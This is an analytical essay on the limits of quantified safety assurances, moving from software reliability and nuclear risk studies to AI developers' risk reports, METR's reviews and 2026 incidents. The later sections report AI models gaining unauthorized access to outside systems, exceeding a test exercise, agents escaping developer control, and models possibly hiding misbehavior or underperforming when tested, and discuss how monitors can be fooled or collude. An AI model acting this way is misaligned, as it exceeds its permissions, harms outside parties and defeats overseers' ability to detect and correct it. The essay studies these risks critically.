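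Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, reached the same conclusion with a different statistical method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose software is required to fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, and it just meets that standard. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

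The calculated benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses whatever answer at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a single hour could be as high as 1 in 100.

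John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

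A long test without shared failures would not prove that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of showing no shared failure. Analysts who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

These limits affect some software more than others. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, testing a system that handles one input a day would take about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software handles around ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

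In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever proposed one numerical limit for all systems. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that engineers then had to worry more about whether the test equipment worked properly and recognized wrong answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a reactor designed 20 years earlier.

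### The chance that the argument is wrong

When testing cannot support the required number, people have to rely on an argument, which may be flawed. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A risk assessment gives only P(X|A), but the people exposed to the risk need to know P(X), the overall probability of the disaster.

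Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the analysts reduced their own figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

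*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist had said the chance that it would create a dangerous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues first used retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treated this as a lower limit for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cited hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a wrong dose could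 kill a patient.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about errors in papers. The study used an AI model to check 2,500 published papers on AI, and the model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. Depending on where the papers had appeared, 24 to 36 percent had at least one mistake that might affect the results or their interpretation. People checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83 percent.

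None of these figures is exactly the P(not A) in the formula. Many mistakes don't change a paper's main conclusion, and a risk assessment may be checked much more thoroughly than an ordinary paper. The physics example that Ord and colleagues examined most closely shows that a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

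The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate.

A flawed model had much worse consequences in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The designers understood the underlying physics but applied it with too narrow a model. Banks that relied on a bell curve to calculate their value-at-risk made a similar mistake.

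### Events that disable the safeguards

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that nuclear risk assessments contain a systematic error of this kind. An assessment multiplies *λ*, the rate of events that challenge a reactor's safeguards, by *p*, the share of those events that get past them. According to Wortman et al., analysts estimate *p* from the chance that the safeguards are unavailable at an ordinary moment. But the same event can both challenge the safeguards and disable them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

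An invented example shows how large the error can be. A plant loses outside power once every 10 years, and its backup generator is out of service a thousandth of the time. Multiplying the two gives 1 core melt in 10,000 years. If 1 in 20 power losses comes from a flood that also destroys the generator, the true rate is about 1 in 200 years, fifty times the estimate. The generator's maintenance records would not show this risk, because they cover ordinary days.

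The usual calculation of core damage frequency leaves out the covariance between the arrival of dangerous events and the unavailability of the safeguards. Wortman and his coauthors argue that this covariance cannot be negative, since an event can break a safeguard but will not repair one. They conclude that the calculated frequency is always too low when the two are linked, that nobody has the data to correct it, and that regulators should stop using it.

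They describe a real danger but overstate how badly risk assessments handle it. Rasmussen's team, for example, had allowed for the loss of outside power in its failure rate for Surry's backup feedwater. Analysts can make the same adjustment at any branch of an event tree, so the error remains only where they miss or underestimate a link between failures.

The proof also leaves out damage that the event itself causes, because it uses the state of the safeguards just before the event. It does account for whether dangerous events are more likely while the safeguards are already down. If a plant serviced its generators only in calm weather, such events would be less likely during those periods, and the usual calculation would overestimate the risk. The accident record, with about four times as many core melts as WASH-1400 predicted, is better evidence that the early estimates were too low.

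### Which replies succeed

The argument-error formula is easiest to criticize for relying on a guess about the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this criticism and apply it to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should believe the reported risk of 1 in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

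The objection does undermine precise corrected figures. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the earlier example falls to 2 in a billion. That chance should be roughly what a person would have believed without the argument, and sometimes a track record can help them estimate it. Someone who gave NASA's reasoning an even chance of being sound, and otherwise expected a loss in 1 of 25 flights, should have put the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 50. There is no such record for colliders that might destroy the Earth, so the corrected figure is mostly guesswork.

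The correction matters only if there is some reason to expect the disaster when the argument fails. Critics worry that it would make every small risk look large, even that of dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. The correction also makes little difference for lotteries. If a ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw, but rigging would not favor a typical ticket holder, whose chance of winning would still be tiny.

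The online essay *Advancing Certainty* criticizes a common test of extreme confidence, which is to ask whether a person could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once. It suggests the test is misleading because anyone making that many statements would become exhausted and make mistakes. The complaint is fair, but exhaustion can't explain why people who gave million-to-one odds on a short quiz were wrong about 1 time in 20. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that NASA may have dismissed Boisjoly's warning partly because taking tiny probabilities seriously would rule out almost anything. If so, the worry was misplaced, because the risk he warned about was not tiny.

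A stronger reply is that independent lines of evidence can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. They added that even if some were stable, cosmic rays would have made similar ones, and any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

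But experts can share a mistaken theory, just as separate programming teams make the same errors. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, both will fail about 1 time in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the doubt tenfold instead of a thousandfold. In a 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record combined with a long test supports more confidence in software than either does alone, but not dramatically more. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, no one could assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have other protection as well.

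The best defense of risk assessments is that they help engineers rank weaknesses even when the total risk estimate is unreliable. If every accident sequence is ten times more likely than calculated, their ranking is still correct. Wortman and colleagues cite studies that used core damage frequency to compare the benefits of safety improvements and to identify less important safeguards. WASH-1400 correctly ranked small leaks as a greater risk than the sudden pipe ruptures that safety rules emphasized.

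The ranking is less reliable when errors affect some sequences more than others. Suppose the chemical tank with two safeguards could also burst because a weld failed, with a probability of 1 in 5,000 per year. If analysts treated the safeguards as independent, they would rank the weld failure above a double failure of the safeguards. Once they counted the servicing mistakes that disable both safeguards, the double failure would be about five times as likely as the weld failure, and engineers should deal with it first. An omitted scenario does not appear in the ranking. A high rank is therefore a much better reason to fix something than a low rank is to leave it alone, and a regulator cannot use either to determine whether the total risk is acceptable.

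## AI developers' risk reports, their reviewers and the incidents of 2026

No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so AI developers have no accidents to count. They also replace their models too often for any of them to build up a long safe record, so they have to rely on argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its argument in risk reports. These assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, automated AI research, or help with chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

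### Ratings in words

Anthropic published its first such assessment, a trial run, in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, nearly the same rating, and the company's wider risk report that month called the risk "very low". In April Anthropic kept that rating but acknowledged that the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low".

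Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". In effect, Anthropic kept its arguments but allowed for a greater chance that they were wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had recommended in 2008.

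Nobody can tell from the wording how large the April increase was, because Anthropic's ratings have no numbers attached. On NASA's old scale, a step from "remote" to "occasional" meant a tenfold rise in probability, and a step between hazard ratings for airliners is a factor of 100. Anthropic's rating stayed the same after the April increase, either because the increase was too small to change it or because the rating covers a wide range.

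People also understand such words very differently. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

A rating in words is also nearly impossible to check against what happens. One reader might take "very low" to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in a year, and another might take it to mean 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would have a 99.99 percent chance on the first reading and 99 percent on the second, so it would hardly favor either. If a catastrophe did happen, the company could say it had never called the risk zero. With a number, readers could at least repeat the calculation that nearly ruled out 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle.

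A company that describes risk in words can define them by ranges, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it uses "very unlikely" for a chance of 10 percent or less. This would partly address the argument for using words, which is that a number would suggest a precision nobody has. NASA's experience gives that argument some support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that bounding the risk confidently is hard even over a period of months.

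Before July 2026, the other large developers had mostly reported what their models could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar "critical capability levels", and Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A finding that a model falls below such a level is easier to check than a risk rating, because testers can repeat the test. But it isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so these companies had published little that was comparable to Anthropic's ratings.

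METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a common assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted it as a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would begin operating outside their developers' control. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

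The study covered only the four weeks to March 16. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes by agents inside OpenAI to May in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are committed critics of the industry, but if their date is right, the assessment was about two months old when the escapes began.

### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's misalignment argument resembles a probabilistic risk assessment, but it uses words instead of numbers for most of its estimates. It begins with eight pathways to harm. A model might hold back effort on safety research, or actively sabotage it. It might help later misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data. It might copy itself to outside computers, or run undetected inside the company. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

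For these pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and "pervasive" (showing up across many situations), and unknown and "context-dependent" (showing up only in particular ones). The risk from each kind is

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, calls these steps accounting identities in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. He says they are true by definition but help only if someone can measure the terms.

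Two further terms cover harm through unlisted pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment. The first improves on a fault tree, in which an omitted scenario adds nothing to the total. But Anthropic also rates this term low, largely because it has thought carefully and found no other serious pathway. The mechanics had also thought about the problem, yet they failed to notice that branches were missing from a fault tree. Mowshowitz objects that having an answer to eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic designed its defenses with those eight in mind.

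The first of the case's eight numbered claims is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The rest of the case depends heavily on this claim.

| Anthropic's later claim | What happens to it if models can hide what they do |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known misbehavior may be a small part of the whole |
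| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Its absence from tests and earlier models proves little |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, and rare behavior is harder to find to begin with |
| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitors may miss repeated attempts |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same |
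| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | It loses the support that comes from expecting to detect most attempts |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It rests mainly on difficulty and motive, and partly on monitoring |

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes the point, writing that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. The first claim therefore works like the shared servicing crew in a plant with two safety devices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance of an unknown severe misalignment and that safeguards would miss 1 in 20 of the resulting catastrophes. The product is 1 in 2,000. Now allow a 1 in 10 chance that models do have strong covert capabilities, and suppose that in that case the chance of misalignment is 1 in 10 and safeguards would miss 4 in 5. The total becomes

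0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0085,

or about 1 in 120, roughly 17 times higher. Most of the risk then comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong.

The evidence for that claim is fairly good but comes mostly from tests. Models did badly when testers asked them to reason without writing the reasoning down, to leave things out of their written reasoning, or to disguise their actions. A model that recognized the test and had something to hide might do badly on purpose, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its report.

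METR also tested the monitoring directly by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but those monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion is reasonable only if models have to write out their plans where a monitor can read them, so it also depends on the first claim.

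The verbal ratings also hide an arithmetic problem. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating could not have been better than "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet the company believed its arguments supported an overall rating of "very low" until it allowed for uncertainty. If each rating had been a number, someone would probably have caught the mismatch.

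### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The August report also disclosed a scenario that the February report had omitted. In May 2025 Anthropic began running filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped a malicious applicant.

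In a simple common-cause failure, a single setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking of dangerous requests and the logging that should have shown those requests getting through.

Anthropic's February report rated the weapons risk "very low". The company has now corrected that rating to "low" and wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic could have estimated the filters' accuracy perfectly and still have missed the risk from those platforms.

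After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 380 from red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards as part of their job. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

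That is probably right, but the check was weakest in the case that mattered most, a malicious person working as a red-teamer. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, and their requests would have looked like everyone else's. Thirty of about 380 transcripts were found harmless, but at 95 percent confidence, up to about 34 of the rest could still be harmful.

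The company did draw a wider lesson, that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### What METR could see and what it concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments repeatedly, under widely varying terms. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text from the public version if it would help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit, and had asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR agreed that the risk was low, but said its methods would not have been robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

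In March 2026 METR again had access to an unredacted report, this time on Opus 4.6. It reviewed both the original version of February 11 and a revision it received on March 3. METR agreed with the rating, but wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a serious incident. That August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January. This happened in a test with safeguards off, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it does show that incidents may be unknown because nobody has looked for them.

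The harshest review came in May, when METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk that AI would automate AI research or other key fields. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of the report's case relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer choices too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report's argument left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

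On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The argument was flawed but other evidence supported its conclusion, as with the first safety argument for the collider in New York.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment in the August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities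 rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If confidence rests mainly on limited capability, the rating depends on measuring capability well, which is getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" than before about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. The available measures also differ on how large the improvements are. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above the released model Mythos 5 on a general index, which he equates to a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers,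 the score rose from 50.3 to 62.8 percent.

In November, METR had much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

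METR therefore accepted Anthropic's risk ratings in all five reviews while becoming more critical of the reasoning behind them. The ratings may have been right, or the reviewers may share too many of the company's assumptions to see what is missing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. The May and October reviews are evidence that METR does not simply approve what it is shown. But five reviews of one company by one group, based largely on evidence the company supplied, support the ratings much less than five independent reviews would.

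Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August draft, a task that took 24 minutes, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Anthropic staff can check specific criticisms like these, but the model's general approval of the section is much weaker evidence, because a model that was concealing problems would presumably have approved of it too.

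### The incidents

In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI's agents began hacking other companies in July and that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of the month. In August, by their account, the public learned that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards.

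Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Mowshowitz writes that the model did have unintended access in all of these tests, which goes somewhat further than the company's wording. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked the company whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. There was also a fourth, the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts that included this incident, and that staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

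Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude examined those more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding four incidents that the searchers already knew about is a weak test of the search, because a search that catches only about half of all incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all four.

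In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a different kind of case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

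These counts give very different rates. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while 9 in 43 is about 1 in 5, almost 10,000 times higher. Neither is the rate for models in ordinary use. In most of the 141,000 transcripts, the model probably had no occasion to interact with a real system, and the British runs all used the same kind of exercise. As with the record of early rockets, the rate depends on which cases count as similar, but the range here is far wider.

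### What the incidents test

Anthropic had rated the chance that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low". The incidents were break-ins and other unauthorized actions that did limited harm, so they don't refute that rating, just as eroded O-rings on flights before Challenger was lost didn't refute the estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle. The incidents are better evidence about the assumptions behind the rating.

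One assumption, that test environments keep models contained, failed at more than one company, for reasons as ordinary as a wrong setting. Another is that the developer will notice a model's attempts to cause harm. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would be monitored, and that staff would detect at least one and fix the problem. If a monitor catches 3 in 10 attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts all escape notice is under 3 percent. But if there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor is switched off or pointed elsewhere throughout, the figure rises to about 13 percent, and it stays above 10 percent however many attempts the model makes. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the missing weapons filters for eleven.

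Anthropic can fairly reply that neither failure involved its monitoring of internal agents, which matters most for the pathways in its report. The incidents also give some support to its central claim, since the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. One would expect that finding if the models had weak covert capabilities, but also if the search had missed cases that models tried to hide.

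Developers and critics disagree about whether these incidents were cases of misalignment. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. On this view, a model that thinks it is in a simulation is mistaken about where it is. The company later gave up that position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models. The British case is harder to attribute to a mistake about internet access, because the testers had provided that access on purpose.

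The classification matters because the August report counts only misaligned behavior as risk and excludes honest errors. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and that a definition centered on deliberate harm can exclude such events. An assessment that ignored accidental damage would resemble the reactor studies that left out the actions of well-meaning operators.

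### The developers' record of disclosure

Outsiders know most of this because Anthropic disclosed it, which is the strongest point in the company's favor. It raised its misalignment rating about two weeks after disclosing the first three incidents, and it corrected a rating that was already six months old. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who disputes much of the argument, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. According to Cotra, both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

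Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar defense in October in a reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He listed safety measures that had cost the company money and said they far outweighed its mistakes. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress better.

A company can be candid about incidents and still change the standard it holds itself to. In the August report, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old version applied to models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and the new one applies to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a developer that can redefine a threshold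 as its models approach it has some of the freedom NASA used when it raised the amount of O-ring damage it would accept.

None of this shows that Anthropic's models are riskier than its competitors'. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company will appear to have no switched-off filters if it does not look for them or does not report the ones it finds.

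## Which lessons from engineering apply to AI safety assurances

Several researchers have argued that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind older disasters. Barkett and colleagues make the broadest version of this argument. They take four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX and look for them at AI companies. In their account, competition between companies and between countries makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each uneventful release makes the next one seem safe. Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them.

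The evidence includes statements by researchers who resigned, revisions to company safety policies, and OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Barkett and colleagues admit that none of this is conclusive, because companies learning under difficult conditions would produce similar evidence. They also concede that AI failures are harder to observe than an eroded O-ring, and that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were.

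They suggest distinguishing learning from drift by comparing successive versions of a company's safety policy with events at the time. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, and those that follow a competitor's moves would point to drift. The idea is good, but policy documents may not match conduct. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, noted in April 2025 that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to plan for a pause in training. The next year, the company reported slowing part of its training to improve safety. A study of policy wording would record the dropped commitment but miss the slowdown.

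### Dangers missing from the list

Collman and his coauthors wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They share its view that building such a system with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, though their essay does not represent the whole institute's views. Their criticism of company policies doesn't depend on that view.

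A review of the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI found that each mainly listed foreseeable dangers and described how the company would respond to them. None stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, and most made no allowance for dangers missing from the list. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that any danger it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk, but its framework left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand the problem well enough. In the petroleum industry, by contrast, investigators use accidents and near misses to find risks that a company had not formally recorded.

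This lesson carries over easily to AI and probably matters more there, because people use the same model for thousands of purposes that its developer never considered. The missing weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were an omission of this kind. Part of the criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk from unlisted pathways, though only qualitatively.

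Collman and colleagues argue that covering 99 percent of the ways to attack a system may stop only 1 percent of attacks. This can happen when an opponent looks for the gap. If faults arise at random, a 1 percent gap lets through about 1 percent of them. How much an omission matters therefore depends on whether a person or an AI model would search for it.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can reply that they do not rely on any single safeguard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in the *International AI Safety Report* with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The slices are safety training, filters on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. They consider every current safeguard flawed but think layering them can offer much stronger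 protection.

Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random. They add that organizations often multiply small failure probabilities, sometimes accepted from a part's manufacturer without checking, and then ignore the tiny result.

The objection is especially strong for AI because attackers look for holes in the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at slipping a malicious instruction past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7 percent chance of success. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers learn from their failures. A calculation that assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance that an attacker eventually gets through.

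Safeguards can share a weakness even without an outside attacker. If a developer used one copy of a model to monitor another, the two copies would have the same blind spots and might cooperate. A less capable monitor would avoid that problem but be easier to fool. Layered safeguards are still worth having. In the chemical tank whose two safeguards shared a careless service crew, both failed together about a ninth as often as each failed individually. But it would be a mistake to claim the hundredfold improvement that independent safeguards would have given.

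### A record without a catastrophe

*Reflections on safety*, a post by a former spacecraft test engineer who now develops AI standards, applies Feynman's warning about the O-rings to AI. It points out that AI models often behave in ways their developers did not expect, and that surviving such surprises is no guarantee against worse ones. A clean record is still weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

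If people have used a model for six months without a catastrophe, the rule of three excludes only rates above six a year. Counting conversations instead of months does not help. A billion safe conversations would put the risk below 3 in a billion per conversation, but at that rate the next billion could still bring three catastrophes. Those conversations may also involve a different model, so Barkett and colleagues are right to ask for new evidence with each generation of models.

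A record can also look clean because failures are hidden. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written in December 2025 by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares a flat tire, which a driver notices at once, with a flat spare, which goes unnoticed until someone needs it. The author worries that training a model to stop misbehaving in tests may teach it to hide the misbehavior. The essay explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

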